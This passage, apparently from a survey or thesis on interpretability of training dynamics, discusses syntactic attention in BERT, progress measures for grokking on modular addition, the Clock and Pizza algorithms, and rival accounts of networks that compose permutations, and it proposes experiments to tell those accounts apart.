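Chen and colleagues' intervention shows that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, or something close to it, forming during training. It doesn't show that a finished BERT model uses those heads. Suppression produces a different network, which may have found another way to do the task. So the effect of suppression during training and the effect of ablation at the end can come apart:

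| | Ablation at the end does damage | Ablation at the end does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppression in training prevents the behaviour** | Probably needed for learning and used at the end | A stepping stone the network no longer uses, or one that other parts can now replace |
| **Suppression in training leaves the behaviour intact** | Used at the end, but training can find another route; or other parts have merely adjusted to it | A side effect, or one of several parts doing the same job |

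People read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so a language model's probabilities can help predict reading times. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports that these predictions improve early in training, then get worse even as the loss keeps falling. The turning point comes at about the time that induction heads and syntactic heads form. To test whether these heads cause the decline, Aoyama and Wilcox ablated heads one at a time in five models. They computed 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and how its removal affected the predictions, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

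Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer models with Chen and colleagues' penalty on syntactic attention. This lowered the models' grammar scores, as it had in BERT, but by the end of training they usually predicted reading times better than the normal model. A similar penalty on induction heads had mixed effects. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, and that the heads don't cause the decline in reading-time predictions. If so, this is the stepping-stone case, except that the structure leads to something unwanted. However, removing heads one at a time can miss a group that does the same job, as Singh and colleagues found with induction heads, so the heads may have been responsible after all.

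For grammar in BERT, it would help to fork training at two checkpoints, one at about 15,000 steps, just before syntactic attention jumps, and one at about 50,000 steps, well after grammar has improved. From each checkpoint, some copies would train normally, some with the penalty on syntactic attention, and some with a penalty on attention between unrelated pairs of words. If only the early penalty on syntactic attention damaged grammar, the network would seem to need the heads to learn grammar but not afterward. If the late one did too, the network would seem to still depend on them, though training could also have been repairing the damage in the meantime. Ablating the whole group of heads in the normally trained copies, on both familiar and unusual sentences, would then test directly whether the finished network uses them.

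## Progress measures in modular addition

A researcher who wants to fork a run just before a mechanism forms has to know when that happens, and accuracy can be a poor guide. An extreme case is grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on datasets generated by simple rules. Some networks were perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and became perfect on the new ones much later.

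A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, before the network's behaviour changes. The best-known progress measures come from a small transformer trained on modular addition. Researchers first worked out the transformer's algorithm and then built the measures from it, so it is hard to say how far the measures can confirm that algorithm.

### A measure derived from theory

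The idea of a progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a row of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, at positions the network has to discover. With 50 numbers per row and 3 relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two positions right is no better than one with none right, because its answers are still uncorrelated with the labels. In most of the networks trained on this task, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

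Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that training finds the relevant inputs by random search. In a million runs, they saw no successes near the start, when a random search would succeed most often. They also calculated how training first changes the weights. In one example, a neuron adds up five inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the label is the product of two of the inputs. For a simple loss that rewards outputs with the same sign as the label, the first gradient has size 0.1875 on each relevant weight and 0.0625 on each irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. Training amplifies it step by step, but the loss doesn't fall until the relevant weights have outgrown the others.

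This suggested a progress measure, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

max over i of |w_i at step t − w_i at step 0|.

It grew during the plateau, and the curve looked clearly different when the researchers trained on noise.

### Adding with angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, first finding a trained network's algorithm and then using it to define progress measures. The task was addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around after 112, so 70 + 60 gives 17. They used weight decay to train a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

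The algorithm treats numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 hours. For a whole number k, which Nanda and colleagues call a frequency, each number n corresponds to the angle θ_n = 2πkn/113. To add a and b, the network goes through four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of θ_a and of θ_b.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these in pairs to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
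   cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a × cos θ_b − sin θ_a × sin θ_b
   sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a × cos θ_b + cos θ_a × sin θ_b
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θ_a + θ_b) × cos θ_c + sin(θ_a + θ_b) × sin θ_c.
   The weights hold cos θ_c and sin θ_c as fixed numbers, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the results for several values of k. This gives each candidate a score, and the highest score wins.

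The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer. An attention head can do some of the multiplying in step 2 because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both depend on the input.

We can do the same sum by hand with modulus 5. Take 3 + 4, which should give 2. With k = 1, each unit is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Step 2 gives

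cos = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
sin = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588,

which are the cosine and sine of 144°, or two units. The table has the scores from step 3, for this frequency and for k = 2, where each unit is 144°.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
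| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but with a lead of only 0.69 over the runners-up. Adding the scores from both frequencies widens the lead to 2.5. With modulus 113, the lead from a single frequency is much smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

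The fully trained network relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. They trained four more networks from other random seeds and found the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies that differed from seed to seed.

### Ablating the waves

Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm on the final network. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the key frequencies from those scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the score was slightly harmful noise.

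The researchers also intervened inside the network. If it uses the algorithm, ten directions in the neurons' activations should carry the answer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change.

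These tests are good evidence that the network computes its answers with these five waves. They depend only on the final weights, so they would have given the same results without checkpoints from earlier in training.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

To follow the algorithm through training, Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two numbers that they could compute at any checkpoint. For each candidate c, the network's scores for all pairs form a 113 × 113 grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites such a grid exactly as a constant plus a weighted sum of waves in a and b. Write S_c(a, b) for the full score, m_c for the constant, and K_c(a, b) for the terms that belong to the key frequencies. Step 2 uses four products of sines and cosines per frequency, so K has 20 terms. Then

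restricted loss = the loss when the scores are m_c + K_c(a, b)

excluded loss = the loss on the training data when the scores are S_c(a, b) − K_c(a, b).

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if it had only the key frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on its training examples without those frequencies. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect it.

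Excluded loss can rise while the ordinary training loss stays near zero. Suppose memorisation alone puts the right answer's score 10 above all the others on a training example. Both losses are then log(1 + 112 × e^−10), or about 0.005. Later, memorisation contributes only 2 of that lead and the key frequencies contribute 8. The ordinary loss is the same, but the excluded loss, which leaves out the key frequencies' contribution, is log(1 + 112 × e^−2), or about 2.8.

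Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with the training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network gradually comes to rely on the key frequencies for examples it had memorised, although its training and test losses stay flat. The sum of the squared weights also falls in this phase, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. During cleanup, that sum and the test loss both fall sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the generalising circuit forms well before grokking, and that test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the remains of the memorised solution. Until then, scores from the memorised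 solution interfere with the circuit's answers to new sums. Deleting everything but the key frequencies at an intermediate checkpoint would have made the network more accurate.

The boundary between the last two phases isn't sharp. The restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends when the test loss starts to drop, so the circuit may still be growing while the network generalises. The order may also depend on the setup. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, the circuit became concentrated during the delay before generalisation, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the waves became sparse mostly during cleanup.

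### How much was guaranteed

Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the final network and then measured them at earlier checkpoints, so some features of the curves were certain in advance. The restricted loss had to start high, because an untrained network can't add, and end low, because the ablations had already shown that these frequencies carry the final network's answers. For similar reasons, the excluded loss had to end high.

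Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps to predict when training will succeed, and they note that some of these are trivial. For example, if an algorithm tries every set of positions in a fixed order, the step number is a progress measure. They therefore used their curves to argue against random search, and stated that the curves were not further evidence that training finds the right positions through Fourier gaps.

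In Nanda and colleagues' curves, the excluded loss began to rise at around epoch 1,400. If the network had instead found the algorithm by chance at around epoch 9,400, as a random walk among solutions might, the excluded loss would have stayed low until then. The early rise is therefore much more likely if the circuit grew gradually. The low final value of the restricted loss is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The curves are thus evidence about how the network learned, but they add little to what the ablations show about which algorithm it learned, since a rival algorithm built on the same waves could produce similar curves.

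Nanda and colleagues partly answer the charge of circularity. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same waves, so there are only 56 distinct frequencies. A researcher can compute the excluded loss for each one at every checkpoint and take the largest. Nanda and colleagues report that this gives broadly similar curves. The method does not require knowing which frequencies the final network will use, though a researcher still has to know that waves matter.

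A long training run is not enough to make the excluded loss rise. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, it never generalised, and the excluded loss didn't rise.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same pattern of restricted and excluded loss in a network that learned to combine permutations of five objects. The three phases are therefore less likely to be peculiar to addition, but the measures again came from analysing the finished network. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) avoids this with measures that need no analysis of the task. These measures are harder to connect to a particular algorithm, so a researcher can use them to see that something is forming but not to check a specific explanation.

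Even a signal that reliably comes before grokking may not cause it. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) claimed that a synchronisation of Fourier waves was a causal precursor of grokking. The evidence was an experiment that changed the weight decay after synchronisation but did not change synchronisation itself. The revised version withdraws the claim and adds that memorisation comes earlier than synchronisation, and that synchronisation predicts the time of grokking poorly.

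### Predictions from circuit efficiency

A theory gets stronger support when it predicts something that nobody has seen yet. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why a network with a perfect training score would replace its solution at all. Their explanation starts from the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on the data + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

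where α sets the strength of the weight decay. A network with perfect accuracy can still reduce the first term by making its right answers more confident, but that usually takes larger weights, which increase the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, weight decay favours the more efficient one.

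They then ask how efficiency depends on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows because it has to store each new example, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Above that size, training should eventually favour the generalising circuit. If that circuit is also slower to learn, the result is grokking, in which the network memorises first and later switches to the generalising circuit because it fits the same data with smaller weights.

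Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about efficiency directly. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and they needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew. In networks that used almost only the Fourier algorithm, dataset size did not affect how large the weights had to be.

The theory also predicted a new behaviour, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset of its data below the critical size, memorising is the more efficient solution, so the network should lose its perfect general solution and go back to memorising. In the experiments, test accuracy stayed high when the remaining dataset was large and fell to nearly zero when it was small, with a sharp transition between the two. Also as predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the dataset size at which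 the transition occurred.

Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but this doesn't easily explain ungrokking, because the researchers removed examples without adding any. A general tendency to forget wouldn't obviously produce a sharp threshold either, or one that doesn't depend on weight decay. The researchers also found ungrokking on several other tasks.

Varma and colleagues' other new behaviour, semi-grokking, supports the theory less strongly. According to the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size might semi-grok, ending up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy, or it might settle entirely on one circuit. Finding no semi-grokking therefore wouldn't have refuted the theory. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one of them ending at 83% test accuracy.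 Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is better confirmation than a smooth progress-measure curve computed on saved checkpoints, because the experiment could easily have failed and the researchers hadn't seen its result when they built the theory. It confirms that the network has a general solution that needs a small parameter norm and a memorised one that needs a larger norm as the dataset grows. The theory would predict the same threshold dataset size for any general solution with an equally small norm, whether or not it used sines and cosines. The evidence for the Fourier algorithm comes mainly from the final network.

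The theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that ordinary training has some other, weaker preference for efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. The theory's division into two separate circuits may also be too simple. In the small transformers of *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), grokking recoded a circuit that was already spread across the network, and no module took over from another.

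### Testing the measures in advance

Nanda and colleagues say that their measures can't predict when a network will grok. Later work offers possible predictors. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks grokked when the overall size of their weights had shrunk to a nearly fixed value. At one setting of weight decay, that value stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. The value changes with weight decay and the modulus, so researchers have to measure it for each setup before using it to predict grokking.

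Experimenters have also tried building part of the algorithm into the network's initial weights. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) compared one-layer networks that learned addition modulo 113. With weight decay, 2 of 10 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs from an ordinary start, and 8 of 10 did when their initial weights contained the Fourier structure. Without weight decay, none of the 10 networks with the Fourier start generalised, so the structure helped but was not enough by itself. With a different set of changes, which included holding the network's internal vectors at a fixed length, all 10 networks generalised without a Fourier start, after about 1,240 epochs on average. Faster grokking is therefore not enough to show that an intervention affected the Fourier algorithm.

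A fairer test of the progress measures would use a network trained from a new random seed. At about epoch 5,000, while test accuracy is still near chance, a researcher would compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and record a prediction of which ones the finished network will use. Repeating this at earlier checkpoints would show how soon the prediction becomes reliable. If the predictions held over many seeds, the objection that the measures depend on hindsight would be much weaker.

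Researchers could then test whether the growing waves matter by training copies of the network from the same checkpoint. Throughout this training, they would remove the leading frequencies from the scores of some copies, and an equal number of frequencies that had not grown from the scores of the others. If only the first group grokked late, the waves that the measure picked out would help cause generalisation. The copies might also recover by building the same algorithm on other frequencies. In that case the algorithm would matter more than the particular waves, and researchers would have to track all 56 frequencies. As Barez and colleagues note, nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to the training of large language models, where researchers rarely know the algorithm well enough to decide what to track.

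## Whether progress measures can tell rival algorithms apart

A progress measure supports one algorithm over another only if the two would produce curves that differ by more than the variation between random seeds and training settings. Researchers have proposed rival algorithms for modular addition and combining permutations, two tasks that small networks learn by grokking. We can check what evidence separated the rivals and whether any of it came from training history.

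### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They gave the name Clock to the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. Some of their networks used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. Both algorithms place each number n on circles, at an angle θ_n. The Clock then multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle.

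In arithmetic modulo 5, neighbouring numbers on the circle are 72° apart. The sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all give 2. The midpoints of these pairs lie at 72°, 72° and 252°, so all three are on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network finds the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. Twice 72° is 144°, the angle of 2, and twice 252° is also 144° after a full turn.

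A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can produce the absolute value of x if one receives x and the other −x.

For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

Pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

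| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The Pizza algorithm does badly on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

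### Measurements that separate the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that each head gave every position the same weight. They measured two things. Distance irrelevance is

(average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (its spread among all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. It is low if the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

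Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs' embeddings. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so the two responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. After the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

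As attention strength increased between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, which means many used neither algorithm in its standard form.

All of this evidence comes from networks that had already reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums.

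### Why the frequency curves would look alike

Restricted and excluded loss, the two progress measures from Nanda and colleagues, would probably not have separated these algorithms. To see why, write x for θ_a − θ_b and expand the Pizza's extra factor as a sum of waves:

|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos x − (4/15π) cos 2x + …

The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores, cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), multiplied by |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. This factor is a constant, 2/π, plus waves in θ_a − θ_b. The constant gives the Clock's scores at 64% of their size. The waves give terms that use a or b alone, or that combine different frequencies of a and b. Restricted loss leaves out these terms because it keeps only products of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same key frequency. Only the smaller Clock scores remain, so restricted loss would start high and end low for either algorithm.

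Excluded loss would rise for either algorithm too, because the part it removes accounts for about 81% of the variation in the Pizza's scores. But what is left differs. In a Clock network, only the memorised solution and noise remain. In a Pizza network, the largest remaining term is

(4/3π) × cos(θ_a − θ_b) × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c),

which raises the right answer's score when the inputs are close together on the circle and lowers it when they are far apart. If researchers computed excluded loss separately for near and distant pairs, the curves would therefore differ between the algorithms. They could also compute distance irrelevance at every checkpoint. In both cases the final network would already have identified the algorithm, and the checkpoints would add when it formed or whether the network had switched.

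One question about these networks does need checkpoints, which is whether the network with fixed attention relied more on its three companion circles earlier in training. On these circles, numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle lie close together. With only the companions, the network got 16.7% of sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early and compensated for the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. Researchers could test this by ablating the companions at earlier checkpoints.

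### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The dispute over permutations is a harder test, because two groups of researchers examined the same kind of network and disagreed about its algorithm. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Applying one permutation and then another has the same effect as applying a single permutation, which the network is trained to predict from the first two. The networks had one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons, and were trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs.

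Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The simplest useful one is the sign representation, a single number that is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

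1. Look up the matrices of the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined permutation ab.
3. Score each candidate c by multiplying this matrix by the matrix of c's inverse and adding up the diagonal of the result. The total is highest when c = ab.

The Clock is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's scores and almost all of its embeddings. In most neurons, the product matrix accounted for only 11% of the variation, but removing that part raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. They used the final values of restricted and excluded loss as evidence for the algorithm. The curves of these losses had the same three phases as in modular addition, and they used them mainly to explain the grokking.

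Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They proposed that neurons detect whether the combined permutation belongs to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all permutations that move a given object to a given place.

Suppose a pair of neurons has to detect whether two permutations, applied in turn, move object 1 to place 5. One neuron's weights give places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2, it contributes −2 to this neuron. If the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, it contributes +2. The total is zero, and object 1 has reached place 5. If the second permutation fills place 5 from place 4 instead, it contributes −2, and the total is −4. A negative total leaves this neuron silent, but the other neuron has weights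 of the opposite sign and responds. Both are silent only when object 1 ends up in place 5. With a pair for each of the 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any permutation.

### Why the two accounts fit the same curves

These mechanisms give the same results on most of the tests in *A Toy Model of Universality*, even though they sound very different. In the standard representation, the diagonal total for a candidate c equals the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. The coset neurons lower c's score for each object that c and ab put in different places. If these neurons worked as perfect on/off switches, the two sets of scores would be the same except for a shift and a change of scale.

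The two accounts also agree about the hidden layer. We can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a given object goes to a given place. A switch for "object 1 goes to place 5" is one entry of that matrix, and the standard representation is the matrix with one redundant dimension removed. The restricted loss for permutations keeps the part of the neurons' activity that matches the product matrix, so it would also keep the coset signal. Both accounts therefore predict that the restricted loss falls as the circuit forms, and we cannot use the curve to choose between them.

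Coset concentration is a better candidate for telling the algorithms apart. It compares how much a neuron's input varies within cosets with how much it varies overall, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect a low value. Stander and colleagues found that it dropped sharply during training as the loss on held-out pairs became small. But this curve illustrated a finding they had made from the final weights of their networks, where more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration, most of them to an extreme degree.

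### What settled the dispute

Stander and colleagues relied mainly on interventions in 128 finished networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, and flipping both signs left it at 100%, as the cancelling sums require. Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value function lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This fits the coset account, because a neuron that uses the absolute value doesn't need to be paired with another.

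The interventions were weaker evidence than they looked. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

Their own account combines the other two. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each of a neuron's input weights is the position of one of the permuted vectors along a fixed direction. The weights therefore come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen. Because there are only five vectors, the weights take only five values, and each value belongs to one coset, as Stander and colleagues had seen. In the example above, the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 would be the positions of the five vectors along that direction.

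Wu and colleagues also proved that any weights with both properties must have this structure. The disagreement was therefore more about how neurons combine than about what each one does, and neither earlier account had fully described how they combine. Even so, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the coset findings as refuting the claim that networks generally use representations.

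To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. For each explanation, a program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. The program then calculates the right answer's winning margin in the idealised network, and the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. An explanation that captures more of the network gives a higher guaranteed accuracy or a faster proof.

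Researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Proofs based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Proofs based on the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, and on average took a third of the time needed to try every input. The combined explanation failed for about half the networks, and many of these did deviate from it. For example, some had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. A guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the method may have been too pessimistic about details that the explanation left open. The high guarantees are strong evidence for the combined explanation in the networks that have them. All of this evidence comes from the networks at the end of training, not from their training history.

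The closest thing to developmental evidence is a pattern across training runs. The standard representation and its product with the sign both use 4 × 4 matrices. In 50 runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the matrices are the same size. In the combined account, the standard representation needs 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the number of neurons required matches the order of how often networks learn them, but ranking by matrix size does not. The accounts therefore lead us to expect different results from training, although Wu and colleagues knew the frequencies before they explained them.

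### A target computed before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, built a progress measure for permutations that doesn't depend on hindsight. They used only the table of correct answers to compute which 16 of the embeddings' 120 dimensions the network would need. Two sets of 16 dimensions qualified, one for each representation with 4 × 4 matrices.

In ordinary training, the embeddings moved towards one of these sets long before test accuracy rose. When the researchers confined the embeddings to that set from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Rotating the starting weights towards a random set of 16 dimensions did not speed up generalisation. Rotating the embeddings towards the right set at step 5,000 of an ordinary run shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2, so the measure tracks something that affects when the network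 generalises.

Even this measure can't distinguish between the accounts of the algorithm, because the matrix, coset and combined versions of the circuit all use the same 16 dimensions and so predict the same curve. In the controls, embeddings confined to a partial coset basis never generalised, while the full coset construction did as well as the computed dimensions. The network therefore needs the complete set of dimensions, however its neurons process them.

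All 20 ordinary runs settled on the one of the two sets that the coset circuit uses. Jeong and colleagues don't know why, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a possible reason. Giving the other set a small head start in the initial weights changed the outcome in all ten runs at the larger of two settings.

### Algorithms recovered before the network generalises

A researcher can also try to extract the algorithm from an early checkpoint and run it, rather than follow a curve. Swaroop did this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) with one-layer MLPs trained on addition modulo 97. For each neuron, Swaroop found the main wave in the weights for a, b and the output, and recorded each wave's frequency and phase (where in its cycle the wave starts). Swaroop then built a new network with perfect waves of equal height at these frequencies and phases.

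The procedure also worked on networks trained on some wrong answers, which never generalised. The table gives accuracy on held-out sums, averaged over 15 seeds. "Early" means when the network first got 99% of its training examples right.

| Network | Its own accuracy | Idealised with cosine input waves | Idealised with square input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, early | 0.0% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
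| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| 30% wrong labels, early | 0.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.4% | 94.3% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gives about 1%, so the information comes from the trained weights. The most important part is that each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already encodes when it has only memorised its data.

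That conclusion needs a qualification, because the procedure itself makes the waves clean and their heights equal, and it leaves out biases (constants added to each neuron's input). When Swaroop used the networks' learned heights and biases, accuracy at the early checkpoint dropped to between 37% and 63%, depending on the amount of wrong labels. A researcher can also recover an algorithm from weights that don't produce its answers. When the training data included wrong labels, the extracted network reached 95.8% accuracy, but the real one got almost every new sum wrong, so an explanation of the real network has to account for its failure.

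Swaroop also had to choose between two descriptions of the weights, cosine waves and square waves. The idealised networks based on each have nearly the same accuracy, and by the end of training with correct labels they are practically tied. Networks with other activation functions don't learn square waves, yet the square-wave versions of most of them were still nearly perfectly accurate. Swaroop identified the square waves by comparing the final weights directly with both shapes.

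### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Curves can also differ when the algorithm is the same. Sager and colleagues, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained their networks on modular addition with different learning rules (ways of turning errors into changes of the weights). They found the same Fourier algorithm under every rule that led to grokking, and checked that it was not the Pizza. What changed was the number of neurons that took part. They measured it as

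effective number of neurons = (sum of a_j)² ÷ (sum of a_j²),

where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four equally strong neurons count as 4, while strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as only 1.6.

Sager and colleagues found that the first hidden layer ended with about 154 effective neurons out of 256 under the standard rule, but about 254 when they rescaled the gradients so that each neuron received an equally large learning signal. The equalised networks learned the same Fourier algorithm as the ordinary ones while keeping nearly all their neurons effective. The fall to about 60–67% that happens before ordinary networks generalise is therefore not a reliable sign that the algorithm is forming.

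The circuit can even spread out after grokking. When the researchers switched a finished network to the equalised rule, the effective share of neurons rose from 60% to more than 95% within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. Circuit size therefore reflects the training procedure as much as the algorithm. It still helps predict how quickly a network learns its next task. The concentrated networks learned subtraction in 640 epochs and the distributed ones took 1,540, largely because the concentrated ones had nearly idle neurons to use.

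### Experiments on which the rivals would disagree

For addition, researchers could train many networks with attention strengths near the value at which networks start to learn the Clock algorithm instead of the Pizza. At each checkpoint, they would record distance irrelevance and measure excluded loss separately for near and distant pairs. They would then predict which algorithm each network would use before looking at the final networks. If predictions based on checkpoints from before test accuracy rose proved correct, the checkpoints would reveal the choice of algorithm early. They would also show whether any networks switch algorithms during training, which the final weights can't show.

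For permutations, researchers would have to interfere with training. They could fork a run before the standard representation has formed and penalise some copies whenever a neuron's input weights become constant on cosets. Weights can avoid this penalty and still use all 16 dimensions of the representation, as Wu and colleagues show with an example. Other copies would get an equally strong penalty for grouping permutations into arbitrary sets of the same size. If the network multiplies matrices in some way that doesn't depend on cosets, both sets of copies should generalise at about the same time. The coset and combined accounts predict that the copies with the coset penalty will generalise late or not at all. Late generalisation would show that learning depends on the coset structure, but researchers would still need to test the normally trained copies to establish how they compute their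 answers.

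## Training stages found with the local learning coefficient

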